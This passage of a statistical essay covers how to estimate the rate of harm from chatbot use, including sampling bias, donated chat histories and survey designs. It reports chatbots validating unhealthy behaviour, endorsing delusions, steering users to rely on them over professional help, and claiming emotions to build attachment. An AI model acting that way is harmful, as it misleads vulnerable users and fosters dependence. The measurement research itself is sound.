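Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and some more than twice as often. But emotional use was very uneven among power users. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 who mostly used English. For most classifiers, the majority of these people showed the cue rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

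This was a tenth of an extreme group, so the result does not mean that a tenth of all ChatGPT users are emotionally involved with it. The researchers also ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

The survey found only small differences between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The 4,076 responses came from people who chose to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, and people who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones would not have seen the survey, so it may have missed some of the most intensive users.

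### Why random conversations come from talkative users

If researchers draw conversations at random, someone with 50 conversations is 25 times as likely to appear as someone with two. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Rao (1984) traces the theory to Ronald Fisher's 1934 work on how the method of finding cases affects estimates of their frequency.

In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, of whom 90% hold two conversations a week and 10% hold 50. The heavy users' conversations are ten times as likely to be harmful as the other users'.

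| | Light users | Heavy users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations per person each week | 2 | 50 | 6.8 |
| Total conversations | 1,800,000 | 5,000,000 | 6,800,000 |
| Share of conversations that are harmful | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.076% |
| Harmful conversations | 180 | 5,000 | 5,180 |

Heavy users are 10% of the people but have 74% of the conversations. Users average 6.8 conversations a week, but the person behind a randomly drawn conversation averages about 37.

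The usual correction is to weight each sampled conversation by the inverse of its user's volume. If v is the number of conversations the user had that week, and y is 1 when the user has some characteristic and 0 otherwise, then

share of users = sum of (y / v) / sum of (1 / v)

A random sample of 680 conversations would contain about 180 from light users and 500 from heavy users. Weighting each conversation from a light user by 1/2 and each from a heavy user by 1/50 gives totals of 90 and 10, which restores the true proportions of 90% light users and 10% heavy users. This is a form of inverse probability weighting. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) traces the method from its use in survey sampling.

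The weighted result is the share of users who had a harmful conversation only if y describes the user, so researchers would have to check everything each sampled user wrote that week. If they record only whether the sampled conversation was harmful, the result is 0.019%, which is the average of each user's own share of harmful conversations.

### One conversation rate, many user rates

If harms occur independently across conversations, a heavy user's chance of having at least one harmful conversation in a week is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, which gives 4,879 heavy users. Another 180 light users bring the total to 5,059, or about 0.5% of the million users.

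Harm may instead be concentrated in a few users, for example if they have the same delusional conversation day after day. If each affected heavy user has 25 harmful conversations, the 5,000 harmful conversations involve only 200 heavy users. Adding the 180 affected light users gives 380 people, or about 0.04% of users. The conversation rate is 0.076% in both cases, but the user rates differ by a factor of 13.

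The general conversion is

share of users affected = conversation rate × conversations per user / harmful conversations per affected user

In the example, 0.076% × 6.8 is about 0.52%. The last number in the formula is 1.02 if harms are independent and 13.6 if they are concentrated. Researchers can't estimate that number from a random sample of conversations unless they know which conversations belong to the same person.

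OpenAI's estimates allow a rough version of this calculation, because the company published rates for both users and messages. Its 800 million users send 18 billion messages a week, an average of 22.5 each. If 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, those users average about 3.2 such messages a week (anywhere from 1.5 to 5, given the rounding). This is fewer than one might expect from accounts of delusional spirals. Perhaps most flagged users mention something alarming once or twice, while a small number send hundreds of such messages. False alarms would also lower the average, since they probably tend to be isolated.

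### From weeks to a year

Weekly rates can't be added up to get a yearly rate, because some of the same people return each week. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults whether they had used AI for companionship or emotional support. They found that 8% did so weekly, which would add up to 416% over 52 weeks, but only 33% had done so at all in the past year.

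For a fixed group of users, the correct formula is

yearly share = 52 × average weekly share / average number of affected weeks per affected person

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% could therefore mean a yearly share of 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, or 3.6%, if nobody shows signs in more than one week. If the average affected person shows signs in ten weeks of the year, the yearly share is about 0.36%. OpenAI could easily work out which figure is closest by linking each user's data across weeks.

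The next table extends the invented example to a year, assuming that heavy users stay heavy and nobody joins or leaves.

| How the harm falls | Users affected in a week | Users affected in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently in every conversation | 0.51% | 10.2% |
| 25 conversations per affected heavy user, different people each week | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| 25 conversations per affected heavy user, the same people each week | 0.04% | 0.04% |

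Even when harms are independent, the yearly share is much less than 26%, which is 52 times the weekly share. By the end of the year, about 93% of heavy users have had at least one harmful conversation, so most new harms happen to people already counted.

A real service also gains and loses users during the year, so more people use it in a year than in any one week. The denominator of a yearly rate must include all of them.

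### Does using a chatbot more cause more harm?

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked AI sites and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

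Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16. Giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues for help instead.

Dropout could account for some of the difference in loneliness. In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Dropout would explain the whole 0.10 difference only if the people who left the one-day group had improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed, with no such gap in the two-week group. That seems unlikely, and the result was similar when the researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout.

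The effect of stopping ChatGPT on loneliness did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day, although the heaviest users should benefit most if the amount of use drives the harm. People with older accounts did benefit more. But participants estimated their own daily use, which adds noise, and everyone used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether light users would benefit less.

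Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for the 2025 trial, and 981 completed it. All participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, so the trial had no group that went without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

Phang and colleagues reported better well-being among people assigned to voice, after controlling for how long they used it. But the assigned mode may have changed how long people talked, and controlling for something the assignment affects can undo the benefit of randomisation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised summary of the trial, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions but consistently worse outcomes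 among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

That last finding comes from a randomised trial, but it is observational because nobody assigned how much people used ChatGPT. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Adjusting for how much people socialised at the start would leave the correlation almost unchanged, at about −0.22. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but they also tended to socialise a little more by the end, probably through regression to the mean. The adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as a break-up that led someone to see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more.

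### What confounding does to the slope

A confounder is something that affects both use and harm. Suppose people in a personal crisis have a 1% risk of some harm and everyone else has a 0.1% risk, however much they use a chatbot. If half of heavy users are in a crisis but only 5% of light users are, the risk is 0.55% among heavy users and 0.145% among light users. The risk is nearly four times as high among heavy users, even though heavy use does nothing to raise it.

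Phang and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, most of their classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers instead decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

The effect of AI emotional support may also depend on whether people choose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which includes the same 981-person trial, concludes that AI support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences whether or not they do. A trial that assigns people to talk about their feelings could therefore miss the effects on people who want to.

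Following people over time reduces the problem of reverse causation but doesn't remove it. Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* When they measured loneliness with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Both effects may be real, but Folk and Dunn warn against drawing strong conclusions from exploratory analyses (quoted in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

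Another approach is to match chatbot users with similar people who don't use one. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika. Their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups' posts. But in interviews, users often said they had turned to AI companions after a bereavement or break-up, and matching can't fully correct for such events unless the researchers know about them.

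Confounding and reverse causation can make the slope too steep, but dropout can distort it in either direction. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being at the second survey. This indirect association was 0.03 standard deviations.

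Intensive users were also less likely to complete the second survey. The odds were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity, with other measured factors held equal. The true link is stronger than 0.03 if the intensive users who left were doing worse than those who returned, and weaker if they left because they had recovered and lost interest. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout with a statistical model, but no model can fully correct for people leaving for unmeasured reasons.

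### Scaling down from intensive users

Suppose a good study finds that 2% of people who have 50 conversations a week come to harm in a year. Dividing by 25 gives a risk of 0.08% for someone who has two conversations a week, but this is only right if risk is proportional to use.

| How risk depends on use | Yearly risk at two conversations a week |
| --- | --- |
| Proportional to use | 0.08% |
| Proportional to the square of use | 0.003% |
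| None below 20 conversations a week | 0% |
| 1.5% regardless of use, and the rest proportional | 1.52% |

All four rows match the 2% risk among intensive users. In the last row, the typical user's risk is three-quarters of the intensive user's, but the chatbot accounts for only 0.02 percentage points of it. The invented example with a million users shows the same problem. Heavy users in that example have a 4.9% weekly risk, and dividing by 25 gives about 0.2% for light users. That is ten times their true risk, because each conversation is also less dangerous for them.

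There is little evidence on the shape of the curve. In the 2025 trial, socialising fell and emotional dependence rose most clearly among the people who used ChatGPT longest. That would fit a threshold or a steep curve, but it would also fit if those people already differed from the other participants.

Kirk and colleagues randomised a kind of dose: how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by claiming emotions. Attachment was strongest at moderate levels and weaker at the highest one, where people seem to have found the chatbot off-putting, so increasing a chatbot behaviour can reduce its effect. Their comparison between a month of conversations and a single one could be more informative about the amount of use, but they didn't assign people to those two groups at random.

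### What trials can show about rare harms

Random assignment deals with confounding, but a trial still needs enough cases to compare. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 during a month, the 981 people who finished the 2025 trial, who were split across nine conditions, would include about one case.

Trials work better for common outcomes. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants showed a pattern that the researchers associate with dependence, in which people became sadder when conversations ended but liked the chatbot less. This figure isn't the prevalence of dependence, because 25% of people would show the pattern if each trend were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the other. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The odds of showing the pattern were 1.28 times as high with chatbots that sought a relationship as with those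 that avoided one. That amounts to one extra person with the pattern for every 23 exposed, or a number needed to harm of 23.

The figure of 23 doesn't apply to rarer harms. If the same odds ratio held for an outcome that normally affects one person in 1,000, there would be one extra case for about every 3,600 people exposed. A trial would need roughly 230,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

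The people at greatest risk may also be missing from these studies. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too attached to stop. Researchers can't ethically expose someone to a chatbot they expect to worsen a delusion. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout.

An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 lonelier by three standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect. A small average effect can also cause a proportionally large increase in extreme loneliness. If loneliness follows a normal distribution and everyone becomes 0.10 standard deviations lonelier, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the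 original average rises from 0.135% to 0.187%, an increase of 38%. The trials measured too few people at the extremes to distinguish a small shift in everyone from a large one in a few.

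## Chat histories that users donate or share

Researchers outside the AI companies can't draw a random sample of users from a company's records, so they can ask people for their chat histories or collect conversations that people have already put online. Both methods provide real conversations, but users choose which ones to share.

### 1,252 complete histories

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studies a panel of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited them between December 2025 and February 2026 through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their whole ChatGPT history, a script on their own computers removed names and contact details, and they uploaded the result for a payment in line with the local minimum wage. The histories contain 202,590 conversations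 and go back as far as December 2022.

These people joined for money, whereas the nineteen who gave their logs to Moore and colleagues came forward because of harm. The selection ratio for harm is therefore probably much closer to 1. It could be below 1, because someone whose chat history records a breakdown may not want strangers to read it, and someone having a breakdown is probably not doing paid tasks online.

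The participants still aren't typical users. According to the companion paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), two-thirds are men, many are students, and the median age ranges from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Half had 60 conversations or fewer, and a quarter had at least 193. The researchers warn against treating any of their figures as national rates.

### How often the health advice was unsafe

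The histories include 15,555 conversations about health, from 754 of the participants. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored ChatGPT's replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score depended on how likely and how severe any harm would be, and on whether the reply included safeguards such as advice to see a doctor. Each conversation's score was that of its worst reply, and a score of three or below counted as high-risk. The high-risk share of health conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

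The same scores give very different rates for different units. The table combines the four countries, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Unit | Share that is high-risk or had a high-risk conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Health conversations | 22% |
| All conversations | 1.7% |
| Participants who discussed health | 57% |
| All participants | 35% |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that a majority of users in every country had at least one high-risk health conversation. Their percentages (51.6% to 61.7%) work only if the denominator is participants who discussed health, not all participants. Those who had any high-risk health conversations had about eight each, over as much as three years.

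No clinician checked the scores. One of the researchers read 100 health conversations from each country and identified a specific failure in all 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk. This is weak evidence that the scores were accurate, because a reader who knows that a reply got a bad score will usually find something wrong with it. The conversations were probably not a simple random sample, which would have included only about 91 rated high-risk. Scoring each conversation by its worst reply also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If Gemini wrongly marked 2% of safe replies as high-risk, a conversation with ten safe replies would have an 18% chance of counting as high-risk.

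The rate also depends on how much information the judge has about the user. Advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The researchers built a profile of each user from earlier conversations and had Gemini rescore 5,657 conversations with the profile included. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk. The scoring instructions allowed Gemini to take off a point for vulnerable users, which accounts for some of the change, but about one conversation in seven lost three points or more.

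Most of these failures concern symptoms and medicines, not delusions or suicide. Between 23% and 34% of conversations about emotional wellbeing were high-risk, depending on the country. In a quarter of the 128 high-risk conversations, ChatGPT validated unhealthy behaviour or encouraged people to rely on it instead of getting professional help. The histories don't show whether anyone was harmed as a result.

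### Conversations that users publish

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for these links and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The dataset therefore includes only conversations that a user published and whose links the archive picked up.

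People probably publish conversations they consider useful, funny or at least presentable. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, a collection of such conversations, as toxic. The same tool had flagged 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for trying out different chatbots. If WildChat's rate were true of all users, a toxic message would be a bit less than half as likely as a non-toxic one to end up in ShareChat. If the LMSYS rate were true, there would be almost no selection against toxic messages. Neither collection is a random sample, so the actual strength of selection in ShareChat remains unknown. The choice of detector also matters, since a second one flagged 4.1% of the ShareChat messages it could process.

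Serious harms could be more or less common in shared conversations than in chatbot conversations overall. A user who believes ChatGPT has helped them discover a new physics may be eager to publish the conversation, while a suicidal user is likely to keep theirs private. ShareChat also can't give a rate per person, because only the Perplexity data identify which conversations come from the same user.

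### Reweighting the donors

Post-stratification is a standard correction for a sample with the wrong mix of people. Applied to donors, it weights each group's rate by that group's share of the population, as direct standardisation does. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 users donate their histories.

| | Heavy users | Light users | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
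| Donors | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmed donors | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Rate among donors | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Share who donated | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

Heavy users are 60% of the donors but only 20% of the population. The corrected rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same estimate by weighting each donor by the inverse of their chance of donating. A heavy user had a 3% chance of donating, so each heavy donor represents 1/0.03, or about 33 users. A light user had a 0.5% chance, so each light donor represents 1/0.005, or 200 users. The 30 harmed heavy donors therefore represent 1,000 harmed users and the four harmed light donors represent 800, which together are again 1.8% of 100,000. The two methods agree here because they use the same two groups. Weighting is more flexible, since a statistical model can estimate each person's chance of donating from many characteristics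 at once.

Both methods assume that harmed and unharmed people in the same group are equally likely to donate. Suppose instead that harmed people are five times as likely to donate in both groups. The true rates are then about 1.04% among heavy users and 0.20% among light users, or 0.37% overall. The correction lowers the estimate from 3.4% to 1.8%, which is still about five times too high.

The correct weights in this example would reflect that harmed heavy users had a 14.4% chance of donating and unharmed heavy users had a 2.9% chance. But calculating the 14.4% requires knowing how many heavy users were harmed, which is what the study set out to measure.

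Even without this problem, the weights can be unstable. Meng (2018) points out in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that a small error in a very low estimated probability can produce a very large weight. If a model puts someone's chance of donating at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000, that person is counted as ten times too many users. If the harm is rare, one such person could account for most of the estimated cases.

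### A correction tested on simulated users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like the feedback data inside Anthropic, have the same problem. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a way to estimate a chatbot's overall quality from such ratings. They sort conversations by topic and need three numbers for each: the share of good replies, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and the chance that a dissatisfied user does. The data include only the number of ratings and the share that are positive, so they add outside assumptions that satisfied users leave a rating roughly 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with some room for error.

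The evidence for the method comes from a simulation without real users. Morandi and Viswanathan took 20,000 chatbot replies from a public dataset and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth about which were good. A program then randomly selected which replies received a rating, with bad replies up to ten times as likely as good ones to be selected. The analysis dropped about half of the replies because they didn't fit clearly into a topic.

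| Estimate in the main test | Share of good replies |
| --- | --- |
| Truth, according to GPT-4 | 62.5% |
| Simple average of the ratings | 26.2% |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Proposed method | 54.8% (95% interval 37.6% to 72.0%) |

This is a large improvement, but the assumptions were close to the simulation's own settings, and a real company might guess less accurately. In the simulation, good replies were rated 7% of the time on average, and bad ones were typically rated about three times as often. When the researchers removed this difference, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points and the simple average by only 2.5.

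The method's error ranged from 4 to 13 percentage points across all the strengths of bias tested. That may be acceptable for a quality score near 60%, but for a harm that affects one user in 1,000, an error of 4 percentage points is 40 times the rate being estimated.

### Bounds and a range of selection ratios

Worst-case bounds like Stoye's, which count every non-donor as unharmed or every one as harmed, need no assumption about who donates. If a share f of the population donates and the rate among donors is q, then

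f × q ≤ true rate ≤ f × q + (1 − f)

The bounds are 1 − f apart, where f is the share of users who donated. If 900 of a clinic's 1,000 patients donate their histories and 9 of those 900 were harmed, the true rate for all 1,000 is between 0.9% and 10.9%. For a panel of 1,252 among ChatGPT's 900 million users, the bounds run from almost 0% to almost 100%, no matter how many panel members were harmed.

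A sensitivity analysis is more useful. It recalculates the true rate for each selection ratio in a plausible range, instead of claiming to know the right one. Rearranging the selection formula gives

true rate = q / (q + r × (1 − q))

where r is the selection ratio. Imagine that 18 of the 1,252 donors, or 1.4%, had suffered some serious harm. The table lets r vary from 0.2, where harmed people are five times less likely to donate, to 20, about the highest ratio that Claude's rated conversations implied.

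| Selection ratio | True rate | 95% interval for chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 6.8% | 4.1% to 10.4% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.29% | 0.17% to 0.46% |
| 20 | 0.07% | 0.04% to 0.12% |

Chance makes each estimate uncertain by a factor of about two and a half, but the estimate varies by a factor of more than 90 depending on the selection ratio assumed. Some conclusions don't require knowing the exact ratio. The true rate is above 0.1% as long as the ratio is below about 15, so a reader who finds a higher ratio implausible can accept that the rate is above 0.1%.

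### How 1,252 donors can be worth six

Meng derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average. Let R be 1 for people who join the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for people who were harmed and 0 for the rest. The rate in the sample is the average of R × G over the whole population, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

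error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between joining and being harmed, and σ is the standard deviation of G. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, the middle term is very large and can turn a very small correlation into a big error.

If 0.1% of 900 million users are harmed and the rate in the panel of 1,252 is 1.4%, the error is 1.3 percentage points. The middle term is about 848 and σ is about 0.0316, so ρ is about 0.0005. A correlation that small would usually be considered negligible, but with a harm this rare and a sample this small, ρ could not exceed 0.037 even if every donor had been harmed.

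Such a panel can be compared with the number of randomly drawn users that would give the same typical error. The standard error of a random sample of n users is σ/√n, and setting this to 0.013 gives n = 5.9, so the panel's error is about what one would expect from six random users. (Six random users would nearly always include no cases, giving an estimate of zero, which is almost right, but would occasionally include one, giving an estimate of 17%. The comparison averages the squared errors over both outcomes.) Recruiting 100 times as many donors in the same way would leave the panel's rate at 1.4%, and the panel would still be equivalent to about six random users.

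Researchers cannot estimate ρ from the panel alone, because everyone in it joined. They also need the true answer from another source, which official records provided for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with those records. In April 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week estimated the share of adults with a first dose no more accurately than a random sample of ten people would have. In May it overestimated that share by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4 points. The smaller panel's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

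Analysts had already weighted the Facebook survey by age and gender. A Census Bureau survey that was also weighted by education and race was still off by 14 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, the average error was 37 points in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14 points in one with 2,700.

Vaccination is common, and people readily talk about it. Delusions and dependence linked to chatbots have no comparable official record, so the same kind of error in a panel of donors would go unnoticed.

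### What a panel of this size can find

Even with no selection bias, 1,252 people are too few to measure the rarest harms in a single week. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, the panel would contain 0.9 cases on average, and none about 40% of the time. If researchers found none, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of 0.24%.

Complete histories cover many weeks, so a donated panel could roughly narrow down how persistent these signs are. OpenAI's weekly figure is consistent with a yearly share anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to 3.6%, if different people do. In a panel of 1,252 people who all used ChatGPT throughout the year, that would mean between 1 and 45 people. The panel is also small enough for researchers to check flagged conversations by hand. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the 202,590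 conversations, they could read the roughly 200 false alarms in a few days.

A panel is much better suited to measuring common failures. Suppose the 57% of health users with a high-risk conversation came from a sample in which affected people were five times as likely to join. The true share among similar users would still be 21%. Selection could therefore change the number a lot without changing the conclusion that many people receive high-risk advice, provided Gemini's scores are roughly right.

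Histories also show how the same person's conversations change. The high-risk share rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The pattern held among people who had used consecutive models, so different people joining later can't fully explain the rise, though the same people's questions may have changed. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, did better in India and Nigeria. OpenAI's reported improvements concerned mental health conversations, so both findings may be right.

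In the companion paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella followed 449 people from their first three active months to their last three. The share of conversations in which these people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. A classifier identified these conversations, but human labelers confirmed only 35% of the ones it called expressive, so the true share is lower and the rise may be smaller too.

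The panel is also useful for countries where the companies have published little. OpenAI and Anthropic published worldwide harm rates, which could hide large differences in how well a detector works. In the Indian histories, 89% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to perform a task were in English, compared with only 69% of expressive conversations, where people talk about themselves. A detector that works best in English would therefore miss more cases in expressive conversations. Researchers could measure how many more by having Hindi speakers read a sample of the donated histories.

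## A study design that could produce a defensible rate

Researchers can't tell from a panel of donors how its members differ from other users, but a company with a full list of its users can draw a random sample from it. The design below has four steps, the last three of which use standard survey methods. Pinterest measures rule-breaking content daily in much the same way. Applying these methods to chatbot users, with clinicians as the final judges, is a proposal, as are the additions for studying cause.

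### Fixing the question

The research team should publish its definitions of the outcome, unit, period and population before anyone looks at the data. For example, it could commit to estimating "the share of American adults messaging ChatGPT in a given week of March 2027 who, during that week, express a delusion that the chatbot endorses". If ten reasonable definitions give rates from 0.02% to 0.2%, a team that chooses among them afterwards can make the harm look up to ten times more or less common.

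The unit in this example is the user-week, so reviewers should read everything the person and the chatbot wrote that week. The outcome is a sign of distress combined with a bad reply, both of which reviewers can identify from the text. Determining whether the person was harmed requires other data.

### Drawing users

The study should sample from the list of users rather than from messages, because a random message probably comes from someone who sends many. The list may still leave out people who chat without logging in, and it counts anyone with two accounts twice.

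If intensive users suffer the harm more often, it makes sense to sample a larger share of them. Suppose a service has 105 million weekly users, and the team counts the 5 million who sent the most messages that week as intensive. It draws one in 25 of them and one in 125 of the others, which gives 200,000 intensive users and 800,000 others. These chances are called inclusion probabilities, and the team knows their exact values because it set them.

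The Horvitz–Thompson estimator undoes the oversampling with the same inverse weights as in the donor example, except that here the chances are known:

estimated number of cases = sum of (1 / inclusion probability) over all cases found

An intensive user who is a case therefore counts as 25 users, and any other case counts as 125. A case with inclusion probability π contributes 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes exactly 1. This holds for every case in the population, as long as everyone has some chance of being selected.

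Oversampling by the wrong amount makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. For a rare harm, the most efficient ratio of sampling rates is roughly the square root of the ratio between the two groups' harm rates. If a harm is 25 times as common among intensive users, for example, the most efficient design samples them at about five times the rate of other users.

### Reviewing both flagged and unflagged users

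Clinicians can't read a million user-weeks, so the team samples in two phases. An automated detector scores everyone in the first sample, and clinicians then review a smaller sample drawn from both the flagged and the unflagged users. A user's final inclusion probability is the chance of entering the first sample multiplied by the chance of then being chosen for review.

This example uses only assumed numbers and leaves out the oversampling of intensive users to keep the arithmetic short. One million user-weeks contain 700 cases, a rate of 0.07%. The detector flags 10,000 user-weeks, including 560 of the cases, and misses the other 140.

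If clinicians review 5,000 randomly selected user-weeks, they should expect to find 3.5 cases, each representing 200 cases in the full set they sampled from. The standard error of the estimated total is 374 cases, more than half the true total of 700.

Suppose they instead review 2,000 of the flagged user-weeks and 3,000 of the unflagged ones. Each flagged case then counts as 5 (10,000/2,000), and each unflagged case counts as 330 (990,000/3,000). If a group has N members, a share p of cases and n reviews, its contribution to the variance is about

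N² × p × (1 − p) / n

The flagged group contributes about 2,600 to the variance and the unflagged group about 46,200, almost 95% of the total. The standard error is the square root of that total, 221, which is about 40% lower than before with the same number of reviews.

The team could lower the standard error slightly by moving reviews from flagged to unflagged users. The most efficient number of reviews in each group is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), which here means about 800 reviews of flagged users and 4,200 of unflagged users. With that split, the standard error is 199.

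Graded scores help more. The model that coded the nineteen chat logs scored each message from 0 to 10, and Moore and colleagues assume that higher scores mean more reliable flags. A team could give each user-week the score of its highest-scoring message. This is good enough for deciding whom to review, but it would be a poor way to label people because heavy users would have more false alarms.

Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged user-weeks have middling scores and contain 110 of the missed cases, while the other 950,000 have low scores and contain the remaining 30.

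| How clinicians spend 5,000 reviews | Standard error (true total: 700 cases) |
| --- | --- |
| All at random | 374 |
| 2,000 flagged, 3,000 unflagged | 221 |
| 800 flagged, 4,200 unflagged | 199 |
| 1,200 high scores, 1,100 middling, 2,700 low | 138 |

With only the 2,000/3,000 split, the team would need about 12,900 reviews to match the last row.

Pinterest goes further and uses the score itself to set each item's chance of selection. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, this chance is proportional to

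number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. The score is never used as a label, so a worse scoring model mostly widens the confidence interval and doesn't bias the result. Unlike the design proposed here, Pinterest's design measures the share of views that went to bad content, so an item with a million views counts a million times.

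### The cases nobody suspects

The standard errors in the table make the design look more precise than it would be in practice. In the 2,000/3,000 version, clinicians would find an average of 0.42 cases among the 3,000 unflagged user-weeks, and about 65% of the time they would find none. Their estimate would then be near 560, and the usual formula would give a standard error of only about 50, because a group with no observed cases appears to have no variance. Finding one case would raise the estimate by 330.

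Poisson limits are safer here. If reviewers find no cases in 3,000 unflagged conversations, the 95% upper limit for all 990,000 unflagged conversations is 990,000 × 3.69/3,000, or about 1,200 cases.

Graded scores don't remove this problem. The standard error of 138 assumes that only 30 cases have low scores, and 2,700 reviews can't confirm that. If those reviews find no cases, the upper limit for the low-scoring group is still about 1,300. The high and middling groups would give a fairly reliable 490 to 850 cases. The overall estimate would then be roughly 0.05% to 0.2%, with nearly all of the upper half of that range coming from the low-scoring group.

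Narrowing the range requires reading many more unremarkable conversations. By the rule of three, if about 28,500 reviews find no cases, the low-scoring group probably contains fewer than 100 cases. At 20 minutes each, those reviews would take 9,500 hours of clinicians' time, though a week of conversations about recipes and spreadsheet formulas probably takes much less than 20 minutes to check. That is a lot of time for a university but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

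### Using a model's predictions in the estimate

So far the detector has only decided whom clinicians review. Its predictions can also enter the estimate directly through prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described the method in *Science* in 2023, in a paper cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. It takes the model's average prediction for everyone and corrects it by the average error that people find in a random sample:

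estimated rate = average prediction for everyone + average of (reviewer's label − prediction) in the sample

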